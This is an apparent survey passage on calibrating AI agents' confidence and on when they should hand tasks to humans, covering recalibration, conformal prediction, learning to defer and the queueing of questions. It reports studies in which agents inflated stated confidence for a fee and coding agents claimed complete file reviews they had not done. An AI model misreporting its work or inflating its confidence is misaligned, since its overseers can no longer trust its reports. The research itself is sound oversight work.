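More recent models are often overconfident too, to varying degrees. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence in its answers but was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated the programs they had written by an average of 20 percentage points.

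Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the widest relative gap between estimated and actual success. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7 percent, and it solved 9, or 10.3 percent.

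Part of this gap arises because the model selected the problems with its highest estimates, which are also the most inflated. An agent that acts alone only when it is very sure selects its cases in the same way, as the example with 83 and 97 percent showed, so designers should measure calibration on the cases in which the agent would act, not just on all cases.

The model's ranking was still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

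An agent may also state a probability that differs from what it has reason to believe. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period version of this game. They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true odds. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. Because the model was playing a role with a financial motive, this result doesn't measure its everyday honesty. It does show that better self-knowledge won't make a report accurate when the agent has a reason to inflate it.

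### Correcting confidence with past results

The simplest repair is to record the agent's stated confidence and how its decisions turned out. Suppose the checkout agent has stated about 97 percent confidence for 200 past changes, and 180 were good. The designers can then treat a stated 97 percent as 90 percent, and the agent will ask a human. Platt scaling does this for the whole range by fitting a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success. It cut the calibration error of GPT's estimates from finished repairs, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, from 0.42 to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't state whether they fitted and tested the curve on different tasks, so 0.01 may be optimistic.

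Designers need a long enough record of the agent's changes to tell whether it should ask a human. If 180 of 200 changes were good, the true rate is probably between 85 and 93 percent, which is clearly below the 95 percent threshold. If 27 of 30 were good, the true rate could be anywhere from 74 to 97 percent, so the designers can't tell whether it is below the threshold.

The results must also come from a source other than the agent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) told coding agents to review sets of files. The agents did not read every file in 67.9 percent of runs, and in 80.4 percent of those runs they claimed a complete review in the final report or did not mention the unread files. A calibration record built on such reports would make an overconfident agent look accurate.

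Recalibration can't show an agent which cases are risky. In the extreme case given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a forecaster that always predicts the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any single task. Suppose half of the checkout changes are 99 percent likely to be good and half are 81 percent likely. An agent that estimates 90 percent for all of them asks every time and earns an average of 7. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart acts on the safer ones, asks about the others, and earns 7.8 on average.

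In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) recalibrated the stated probabilities of four small open coding models. This brought the probabilities much closer to observed results, but the corrected scores predicted little beyond each benchmark's overall pass rate.

The curve is also valid only while a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy. If the agent's 97 percent confidence was accurate for small layout changes and it moves on to payment code, where only 80 percent of the changes it rates at 97 percent are good, it will act alone for an expected value of 0 when asking is worth 6. A new version of the model can also make the old curve wrong.

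### Prompting for a different judgment

Adversarial self-review, in which an agent is told to look for bugs in its own work, requires no past results. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, it reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

An instruction like this could lower every estimate, which improves calibration whenever most attempts fail. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by similar amounts on successful and failed repairs (0.12 on one group and 0.11 on the other), and the ranking did not improve. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.18 on failed repairs and 0.05 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08, which suggests that these reviewers found real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant.

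Lowering every estimate by the same amount helps only while the tasks stay as hard as these. If nine in ten changes are good, an agent that takes 15 points off every estimate will ask about changes it could safely publish. An agent can be too pessimistic even on hard tasks: three-quarters of the way through its attempts, Claude's estimates of success averaged 17 percent, but 27 percent succeeded.

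Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent score both its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the user's request is. A single confidence score combines the two, but the checkout agent might be certain that it can code either discount rule and not know which one the shop wants. Matsnev's agent asks for clarification whenever the incompleteness score reaches a set level. Across five models on household tasks, half of which were deliberately underspecified, this raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and unnecessary questions, by 73 percent compared with a single confidence score. Ordinary work may contain fewer incomplete requests, in which case a larger share of the agent's questions would be unnecessary.

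### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the agent itself to give better estimates. His agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, performs household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it chooses an action and states its confidence *c* that the whole task will succeed. It attempts each task six times, and each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0). Every step then earns a reward of

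1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. But the incentive to be accurate is weak when the stated confidence is close to *p*. Stating 0.97 when the truth is 0.90 lowers the expected reward by only 0.005, although this error loses the checkout agent 2 per change.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward variant. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that failure is common. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. The average squared error fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always predicting 5.7 percent would have given an error of 0.054.

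The agent's ranking of steps by confidence is better evidence that it learned something. Among the tenth of early steps at which it was most confident, 56 to 66 percent belonged to successful attempts, up from 49 percent before training. Hathidara separated this gain into two parts and found that the agent became better at recognizing, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Such an agent could hand over unsuitable tasks before it begins, but it would still be a poor judge of when to call for help partway through.

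In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent did learn to tell attempts apart in their first few steps. Hathidara trained it again there, so the result isn't evidence that confidence learned on one kind of task carries over to another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a rule for when an agent should ask a human, and it does not need accurate probabilities. Suppose the checkout agent chooses between two discount rules and should miss the right one at most 5 percent of the time.

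1. The designers collect 99 past cases in which they know the right rule. For each case they record 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to that rule.
2. They sort these scores and take the 95th smallest as a cutoff. In general, with *n* cases and an allowed miss rate ε, it is number (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. In a new case, the agent keeps every rule whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
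4. If one rule remains, the agent acts on it. If both remain, it asks.

Suppose the agent always gave its favorite rule a 97 percent probability, and the favorite was right in 89 of the 99 cases. Then 89 scores are 0.03 and ten are 0.97, so the cutoff is 0.97. In a new case the agent keeps both rules, including the one it gives 3 percent, and asks. Its overconfidence leads to extra questions instead of errors. If the designers allowed a 15 percent miss rate, the cutoff would be 0.03 and the agent would act alone.

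*Robots that ask for help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots with language-model planners. Later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a robot's language model so that fewer options remain, and reports fewer requests for help than competing methods. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a selective form of conformal prediction to translate instructions into formal logic.

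The guarantee is an average over all cases, so an agent could meet a 5 percent limit while often missing on payment code if it never missed on layout changes. The guarantee also does not limit errors to 5 percent of the decisions the agent makes alone. If the agent acts alone half the time and all the misses fall in that half, it errs in 10 percent of those decisions.

The guarantee also requires the new case to come from the same source as the old ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a bound on what happens otherwise. If *d* measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, the allowed miss rate can rise from ε to

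ε + (*N*/(*N* + 1)) × (2*d* − *d*²),

where *N* is the number of past examples. With 99 examples, a 5 percent limit and a modest shift of *d* = 0.1, that is about 24 percent. This is a worst case, but the other repairs in this section come with no comparable estimate of what a change in the tasks could do.

Online versions adjust the cutoff while the agent works, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a success. They can control the long-run miss rate even when the tasks change, as long as the agent learns of its misses. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) covers cases where feedback arrives only some of the time. An overconfident agent is usually in this situation, because it rarely asks a human and the faults in what it publishes may take weeks to appear.

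The agent can get feedback by asking the developer about a random tenth of the changes it would otherwise publish alone. If its estimate of 97 percent is accurate, these checks lower the average result by 0.08 per change. If the true figure is 90 percent, they raise the average by 0.2. In that case, the developer will have blocked about five changes after 50 checks, compared with the one or two implied by the agent's estimate.

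## Learning from outcomes when a handover helps

Knowing its own chance of failure isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to hand over. Suppose the checkout agent is partway through two changes and has a 90 percent chance of failing at each if it continues alone. The coupon change depends on an old rule that the developer remembers, so she has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. The currency change depends on whether the payment provider switches on a feature in time, so her chance of succeeding is 10 percent, the same as the agent's. A success gains 10, a bad change loses 40, and using the developer's time loses 2. If she can't make a change work, she leaves the old page in place.

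| Option | Coupon change | Currency change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue alone | −35 | −35 |
| Hand over | 7 | −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The agent should hand over the coupon change and drop the currency change, but a threshold on risk gives the same decision for both. If the two kinds are equally common, an agent that sees only the 90 percent does best by handing over both, which averages 3. An agent that could tell them apart would average 3.5. A more accurate risk estimate would not close this gap, because the 90 percent is already exact.

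*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines the intervention value as the expected utility of handing over from a given point, and the advantage as that value minus the expected utility of continuing. An agent that can only continue or hand over needs just the sign of the advantage. If the agent can also stop, the advantage is not enough. Here it is 42 for the coupon change and 34 for the currency change, but the agent should drop the currency change. The agent therefore needs to estimate the value of each option, which it can learn to do from earlier outcomes.

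### Learning to defer

Chow's rule for answering or declining puts the same price on every declined case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that price with the loss the expert would incur on the same case. Their model makes a prediction for each case and also chooses whether to keep it (*s* = 0) or pass it on (*s* = 1). Training minimizes the loss of model and expert together:

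Σ [(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (expert's loss)].

They call this learning to defer, and prove that it reduces to the older method if the expert's loss is the same on every case. In their example of the difference, a model that is poor at detecting unpigmented melanoma should still give its own answer if the doctor is even worse at it.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on predictions of reoffending and of illness, with a second program as the expert. In one test they flipped 30 percent of the expert's answers for one group, such as younger defendants, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The trained model handed over more cases from the group where the expert was reliable, and the best combinations of model and expert outperformed either alone. The test favored deferral because, for the defendants, the expert's extra information was whether the person had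 committed another violent crime, which is part of the outcome being predicted.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's own best answer. If consulting the expert carries a penalty, as in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the rule subtracts it from the expert's probability of being right before comparing the two.

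A designer could train the model by itself, estimate *q* separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose 60 percent of the checkout agent's decisions concern payment code, where the developer is always right, and 40 percent concern layout, where she is right 70 percent of the time. A small model can learn both moderately well or one very well:

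| Training | Right on payment code | Right on layout | Right overall, alone | Right overall, with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the model's own accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| For the accuracy of the pair | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

The model that is less accurate alone works better with the developer, because its errors are mostly on decisions she takes over. If she is away and it has to decide everything, it is right 68 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other model. Training a model to work with her is therefore better only if she answers at least 47 percent of the time.

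The error rate of the pair is hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label and minimize a substitute. For each training case, the loss is

−log P(right label) − [expert was right] × log P(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. At the minimum, the model's output for each label is that label's probability divided by 1 + *q*, and its output for "defer" is *q*/(1 + *q*). The denominators are equal, so choosing the largest output applies the best rule. To make a small model concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong, designers can reduce the weight of the first term on cases the expert gets right.

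In simulations with two groups of data, setting that weight to zero raised the pair's accuracy by 6.4 points compared with separate training. The gain on ordinary photographs was about 1 point, but it rose to nearly 8 points with only 2,000 training images.

In a further test, fifty online workers had labeled each image. The simulated expert drew one of those labels at random and was right 95.2 percent of the time. The researchers had expert labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained another model to predict where the expert would err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The model and expert together were right 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for separate training. But the expert received 48 percent of the images instead of 21 percent, and the results did not account for the expert's time. The extra questions were worthwhile only if preventing one error is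 worth asking more than about 23 questions.

### Outcomes that ordinary logs don't contain

An agent's log records only the outcome of the option the agent chose. Suppose the checkout agent kept 100 easy changes and got 90 right, and handed 100 hard ones to the developer, who got 40 right. If the agent would have got only 10 of the hard ones right, handing them over produced 30 more correct changes. The log can't show this gain because the agent didn't attempt the hard changes. Comparing the two success rates in the log would make handing over look harmful.

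One remedy is to hand over a random share of cases, like the random checks that expose an overconfident agent. This shows the average effect of a handover, but each case still has only one known outcome. Zhang, Wan and colleagues instead replayed their agents, two small language models doing household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation:

1. They recorded an agent's run and chose points in it at which to compare options.
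2. They replayed the recorded actions up to each point and kept the replay only if every step matched the original.
3. From there they ran every option: the agent continued, an expert took over, or the attempt ended.
4. They scored each result as 1 for success and −1 for failure, less 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 per step. Quitting scored 0.
5. They trained a predictor on 26 features of the run so far, such as its length, the type of the last action and the agent's stated confidence.

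The trained controller sees only those features and chooses once, with no trial runs. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only what the predictor learned to predict, keeping the features, the type of predictor and the threshold-setting procedure the same. The table gives the regret, here the average utility lost compared with the option that turned out best. The right-hand column shows the results of repeating the test at six evenly spaced points in each run.

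| What the predictor learned | Regret, main test | Regret, evenly spaced points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the expert over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing over to the expert | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 | 0.095 |

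Every predictor that learned about the expert did far better than one that learned only about the agent. The researchers ran each option once per point, but when they repeated the runs five times at 72 points, the best option changed at only three of them.

The failure score did badly because a high score could mean either that the expert was the best option or that quitting was. Among points with a score above 0.7, the expert was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent, and the two kinds of case were mixed together all along the scale.

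Recalibration can't separate them. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. That regret was measured on pooled data, so it isn't comparable with the table. Platt scaling changes the scores but not their order, so if 0.97 becomes 0.90 and the designers move the threshold to match, the agent hands over the same cases. Recalibration helped the overconfident checkout agent because its threshold came from a cost ratio and stayed at 95 percent. Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose their thresholds from past results, so those thresholds already compensated for the overconfidence.

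The advantage of learning about the expert also depends on what the expert can do. When the expert could take only two steps, predicting the utility of handing over gave a regret of 0.316, worse than the 0.232 from predicting failure. Predicting both utilities still did best, at 0.106. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the only help was the same model answering again, a controller trained on outcomes reduced regret by at most 0.03.

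### A test with live handovers

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then tested their controllers on 300 new household tasks. After each step, the controllers decided whether the small agent should continue, quit, or hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4. The researchers had trained the controllers on replays that also used GPT-5.4 as the helper, and did not change them during the test.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks abandoned | Success | Average utility |
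|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue alone | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Decide by risk of failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Decide by learned outcomes | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.01 |

The controller that had learned from outcomes completed 135 tasks, compared with 112 for the risk-based controller, and handed over fewer. It was better in all six groups of runs. Its lead over quitting at once was only 0.03, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain over the risk-based controller came from better handovers and how much from abandoning the right tasks.

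None of the experiments used a human helper. In the replays, the helper was a planning program built into the simulation, and in the live test it was GPT-5.4, a stronger language model. GPT-5.4 took over immediately, and the penalty for each handover was a twentieth of the value of a success. A developer might take an hour to answer, might tire of repeated requests, and would first have to work out what the agent had done.

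Replay is also harder with people. A developer remembers a problem she has seen, so she can't attempt it again from the same point as if it were new. Her attempts also take time. In a separate test with four options, the researchers ran only the 120 extra branches where the predictor's uncertainty was highest, a quarter of the total, and kept 92 percent of the gain. A human helper would have to take over up to 120 half-finished tasks to supply the same training data.

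### Accurate warnings that do harm

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that require combining several documents, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64 percent to between 34 and 39 percent, depending on the form of intervention. With the same critic, GLM-4.7 stayed at 70 percent in the best case and lost about 4 points in the worst.

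Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive only when *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). If 10 percent of the checkout agent's changes are bad and the developer rescues half of them, her involvement lowers the success rate once it spoils more than 5.6 percent of the good changes.

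Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating the failure, rescue and ruin rates in a pilot of 50 tasks before switching a monitor on. In their ALFWorld pilot, the small model Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, and interventions rescued about 12 percent of the failures and ruined about 56 percent of the successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if the model fails more than 82 percent of the time, so it should help a little here. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. A pilot of this size is a rough guide, because 12 percent of the failures is only about five tasks. With three rescues, the predicted gain would be zero.

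They conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent uses a correction. The two are partly linked, since a perfect critic would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. But they report that even perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because the interventions rescued so few runs. Those interventions returned control to the failing agent, and a capable person who took over might rescue many more.

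Failure predictors may also be detecting hard tasks and weak models rather than runs that are going wrong. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that predictors that read a coding agent's run partway through reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score that only counted how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, reading the run did not measurably improve prediction.

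The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção recommend stopping or asking a person when the task is hard, switching models when the model is weak, and retrying when a capable model has had a bad run. An alarm that mostly flags hard tasks is therefore little help in deciding whether to retry. It is also not enough to decide whether to hand over, because a task that defeats most models may be easy for a developer who knows the shop's old rules, or impossible for anyone.

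### Learning from approvals and overrides

An agent can also learn from how people respond to it in ordinary work, without replays. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give a robot four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: a person performs the action.
- Level 1: the robot asks for approval before acting.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
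- Level 3: the robot acts alone.

The robot plans the route with the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of the person's help, and chooses a level of autonomy for each action. It starts without knowing how likely the person is to approve or override each action, and estimates this from the person's responses.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. Having a person open it costs 6, asking for approval costs 1, and opening it alone costs 1. If the person refuses, she has to open the door herself. If she approves with probability *q*, asking costs 1 + *q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 7 − 5*q* on average, which is less than the cost of calling her directly when *q* is above 0.2. A robot that starts with *q* at one half should therefore ask. If it counts that starting belief as one approval and one refusal, its estimate drops to 1/6 after four refusals, and it should then call her directly.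 After eight approvals, the estimate is 0.9 and asking costs 2.5 on average, still more than the 1 it would cost the robot to open the door alone if it could.

Under a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, the robot needs a person's permission to use any level of autonomy not already allowed. They suggest tight initial limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

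They tested the system in simulation, with fixed response probabilities in place of a person. The delivery robot had to learn which crosswalks had poor visibility and what the colors of doors meant in each building. When it repeated one delivery, it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions on the first trip. By the 150th trip it did 87.5 percent of its actions alone and left the rest to the simulated person. By then it had found the best level in nearly all the situations it still met, but in only about 90 percent of all possible situations, since it no longer visited the others. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 trips and 375 responses to find the best level in close to 100 percent of all situations. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane reached almost 90 percent with fewer than 60 responses.

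The robot learns what people permit, which may differ from what works. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. A supervisor who approves everything would lead the robot to treat all its actions as safe, and an overly cautious one would keep it at lower levels of autonomy however well it performed. The robot's own limits can also keep it at those levels. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, a person's correct answers look random to it, so it keeps relying on her.

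### When the expert changes

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot finds the right levels of autonomy, assuming that the person answers consistently and that her habits eventually settle. They suggest an initial training period in which she can watch the robot work. But if a software update changes what the robot can do, her earlier responses no longer reflect its abilities.

The expert may change too, when a colleague takes over or the developer learns a new part of the code. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions pooled from many people, citing evidence that people's judgments share common patterns. A pooled model suits an average expert, so it can send payment code to the one developer who is bad at it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of recent work on experts who differ or change while the system is in use.

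An agent can detect changes in a person's accuracy only on the kinds of decisions it still hands over. Suppose the checkout agent has learned to send payment code to the developer and to decide on layout itself. If a new developer takes over and is worse at payment code, the agent sees the errors in the answers it receives, but if the new developer is excellent at layout, the agent never finds out. To detect such an improvement, it could send a random 5 percent of layout decisions to the developer. As long as the developer is right 70 percent of the time and the agent 95 percent, this lowers accuracy on layout by 1.25 points, in addition to the cost of asking.

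## One person answering many agents

An agent's question also delays every other agent waiting for the same person. Suppose the checkout agent is 90 percent sure of its change, so a perfect check is worth 4, and the developer's time costs 2. Answering takes her five minutes, and each agent behind it in the queue loses 0.3 a minute. If nobody else is waiting, asking has a net value of 2. With one agent waiting, the net value falls to 0.5, and with two it falls to −1. With two waiting, the checkout agent should publish the change without asking, although its confidence and stakes are the same.

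### Searching, working or asking

Wang and colleagues include this price in a model of several tasks, each with its own agent, that share one human. Each task lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase, and includes some work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, an agent can search the records for the requirement or do one unit of the other work. It can also ask the human one question per task and keep working while it waits for the answer.

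In each period, the human is free with probability *a*, and when free she answers at most one question. A central controller decides which agents search, work and ask, and which question she answers. It minimizes the sum of four costs: *w* for each period a task remains unfinished, *c* for each search, κ for notifying her of a question, and η for each answer.

Each failed search lowers *q*(*k*), the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures, according to the formula given earlier. If the records contain the requirement with probability *p* = 0.3, and a search finds it there with probability α = 0.8, the first search has a 24 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has only a 6 percent chance, because a thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the records don't contain the requirement.

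An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when it asks, and the other when it stops searching while its question is pending. If the human is busy, another search is worthwhile when

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

because a success saves the cost of her answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. Suppose *w* = η = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, so a success saves 3. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the fifth search succeeds 4.3 percent of the time and is worth 0.13, while the sixth succeeds 2.2 percent of the time and is worth 0.07. The agent should stop after five failures.

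The threshold for asking rises with the cost of notifying the human, so it can be lower or higher than five searches. At a cost of 60 it is six, one more than the agent would make with a question already pending, because succeeding before asking also avoids the notification cost.

### Asking sooner when there is other work

Other work is a reason to ask early, and Wang and colleagues prove that it can change an agent's best first move. In their example, one search settles whether the records contain the requirement, the chance that they do is one half, the human is free half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are 1. The table gives the expected total cost of each first move:

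| Situation | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

If the agent has no other work, waiting for the human wastes its time, so it should search the records first. If it has a unit of work to do, the human can answer while it works, whereas searching would displace that work. The agent should then ask at once, and if the human turns out to be busy, search the records and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Asking first raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50 to 75 percent.

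The last row describes software that makes an agent stop searching once it has asked. The agent should then search first, because asking gives up the chance to find the requirement alone. Letting agents withdraw questions thus lowers the total cost but increases the number of questions the human answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents by how rarely they ask. They also found that the effect of other work extends beyond this example. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88 percent of the settings examined.

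### Why ranking the questions can fail

When several agents have questions for one person, a simple rule is to score each question on its own task, such as by urgency, and have her answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available, one search shows whether a task's requirement is in the records, and searches and questions carry almost no penalty. Task A loses 4 per period of delay, and its requirement is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B loses 1 per period, and its requirement is there with probability 0.10. Task C loses 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its requirement.

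| Tasks waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first. B will search in the meantime and probably still need her, but delaying B does little harm. If C is also waiting, answering A first leaves both B and C in the queue nine times in ten. If she answers B first, A will probably find its own requirement, and she can then answer C. Any score that depends only on A and B would rank them the same way whether or not C is waiting.

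A ranking can still come close to the optimum. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) ranks delivery robots that share a few human operators. A robot drives itself between waypoints but sometimes gets stuck, say in a pothole, and needs an operator. This is a restless bandit problem, in which processes keep changing whether or not they receive attention, and only a few can receive it at once. Solving it exactly is impractical for large fleets because every extra robot multiplies the number of states.

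Dahiya and colleagues compute a Whittle index for each robot, which is the highest fee per step at which an operator's help would still be worthwhile in the robot's current state. Operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices. With up to four robots and two operators, the cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum, and the gap widened as the number of robots per operator grew. In larger simulated fleets, the index did better than looking one or two steps ahead, and much better than sending operators to stuck robots, which overlooks moving robots that would also benefit from help. The method assumes that the designers know how likely each robot is to get stuck or recover, with and without help.

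### A price for each pair of tasks

Wang and colleagues replace the ranking with prices for pairs of tasks. They compute the lowest cost of each task as if it had a human to itself, V_i, and the lowest cost of each pair that shares one, V_ij. The pair's price is

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

the extra cost of sharing her. If both tasks need her answer and have no other work, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by *a*. For example, if the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period and she is free half the time, the cheaper task goes second and waits two extra periods, so the price is 2. Adding all the pair prices to the costs of the single tasks gives an estimate for the whole group. In each period the Pairwise Coordination Policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

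The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are missing, and it costs at most twice the optimum when every answer must come from the human. Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 artificial groups of three or four tasks, which are small enough to solve exactly:

| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Mean saving from using pair prices instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pair prices | 0.07% | none |
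| Same method without pair prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31 percent are relative to crude rules. Nearly all of them come from each agent properly comparing a search with a question, which it can do without considering the other agents. Accounting for the delay to other agents saves another 1.1 percent on average, although it saved 17 percent in one group. Larger groups benefit more. In separate simulations, the average saving from pair prices grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. A developer with three or four agents therefore gains little from coordinating their questions centrally.

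In a further test, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four. It extracted supplier quotes, calculated costs, searched packets of documents for a missing delivery limit and chose a supplier. A scripted human supplied the true limit whenever a question reached the front of the queue. The policies controlled only when each agent searched, worked or asked.

The agents made no mistakes, so the differences in cost came entirely from coordination. When the human was always free and searches were costly, the policy with pair prices, the policy without them, and the policy of always asking had the same cost. When she was free a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, pair prices reduced cost by 11.2 percent. There, a successful search saves one agent 4.5, and the first search succeeds with probability 0.24, so its expected value is 1.08, less than it costs.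 But if three other agents are waiting with nothing else to do, a success also shortens each of their waits by four periods, which raises the expected value to 0.24 × 16.5, or about 4.

The 11.2 percent is an average over ten groups with a standard deviation of 27 points, so it is weak evidence by itself. The model's predicted saving of 9.4 percent for these groups gives it some support. The test provides no evidence about people, because the script never misread a question or gave a wrong answer.

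### What the model takes as known

Wang and colleagues assume that successful searches and the human's answers are always correct, and that the controller knows how often the human is free and how likely the records are to contain each requirement. When they gave the policy wrong values for these probabilities, its mean cost above the optimum rose from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent, but the worst case rose from 1.8 to 10.3 percent. When they understated the human's availability by 0.2, the version without pair prices did better on average.

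An agent in this model also can't act on its best guess, an option that was central to the earlier cost comparisons. The checkout agent at the start of this section stopped asking when the queue grew because it could publish the change itself. A real agent might do the same, and whether that is an improvement depends on how well it estimates its own accuracy. People also often check in, answer several questions and leave, rather than becoming free at random for one question at a time as the model assumes, so agents should have their questions ready when someone arrives.

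### Interruption budgets

Limiting how many questions an agent may ask requires none of these probabilities. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested such interruption budgets on eight language models in four customer-service settings, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used up 1 to 3 units of the user's attention, including penalties for low value and poor readability. Confirmations that the shop's or airline's rules required didn't count toward the limit. Without a limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per conversation and scored 49.4 out of 100.

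| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

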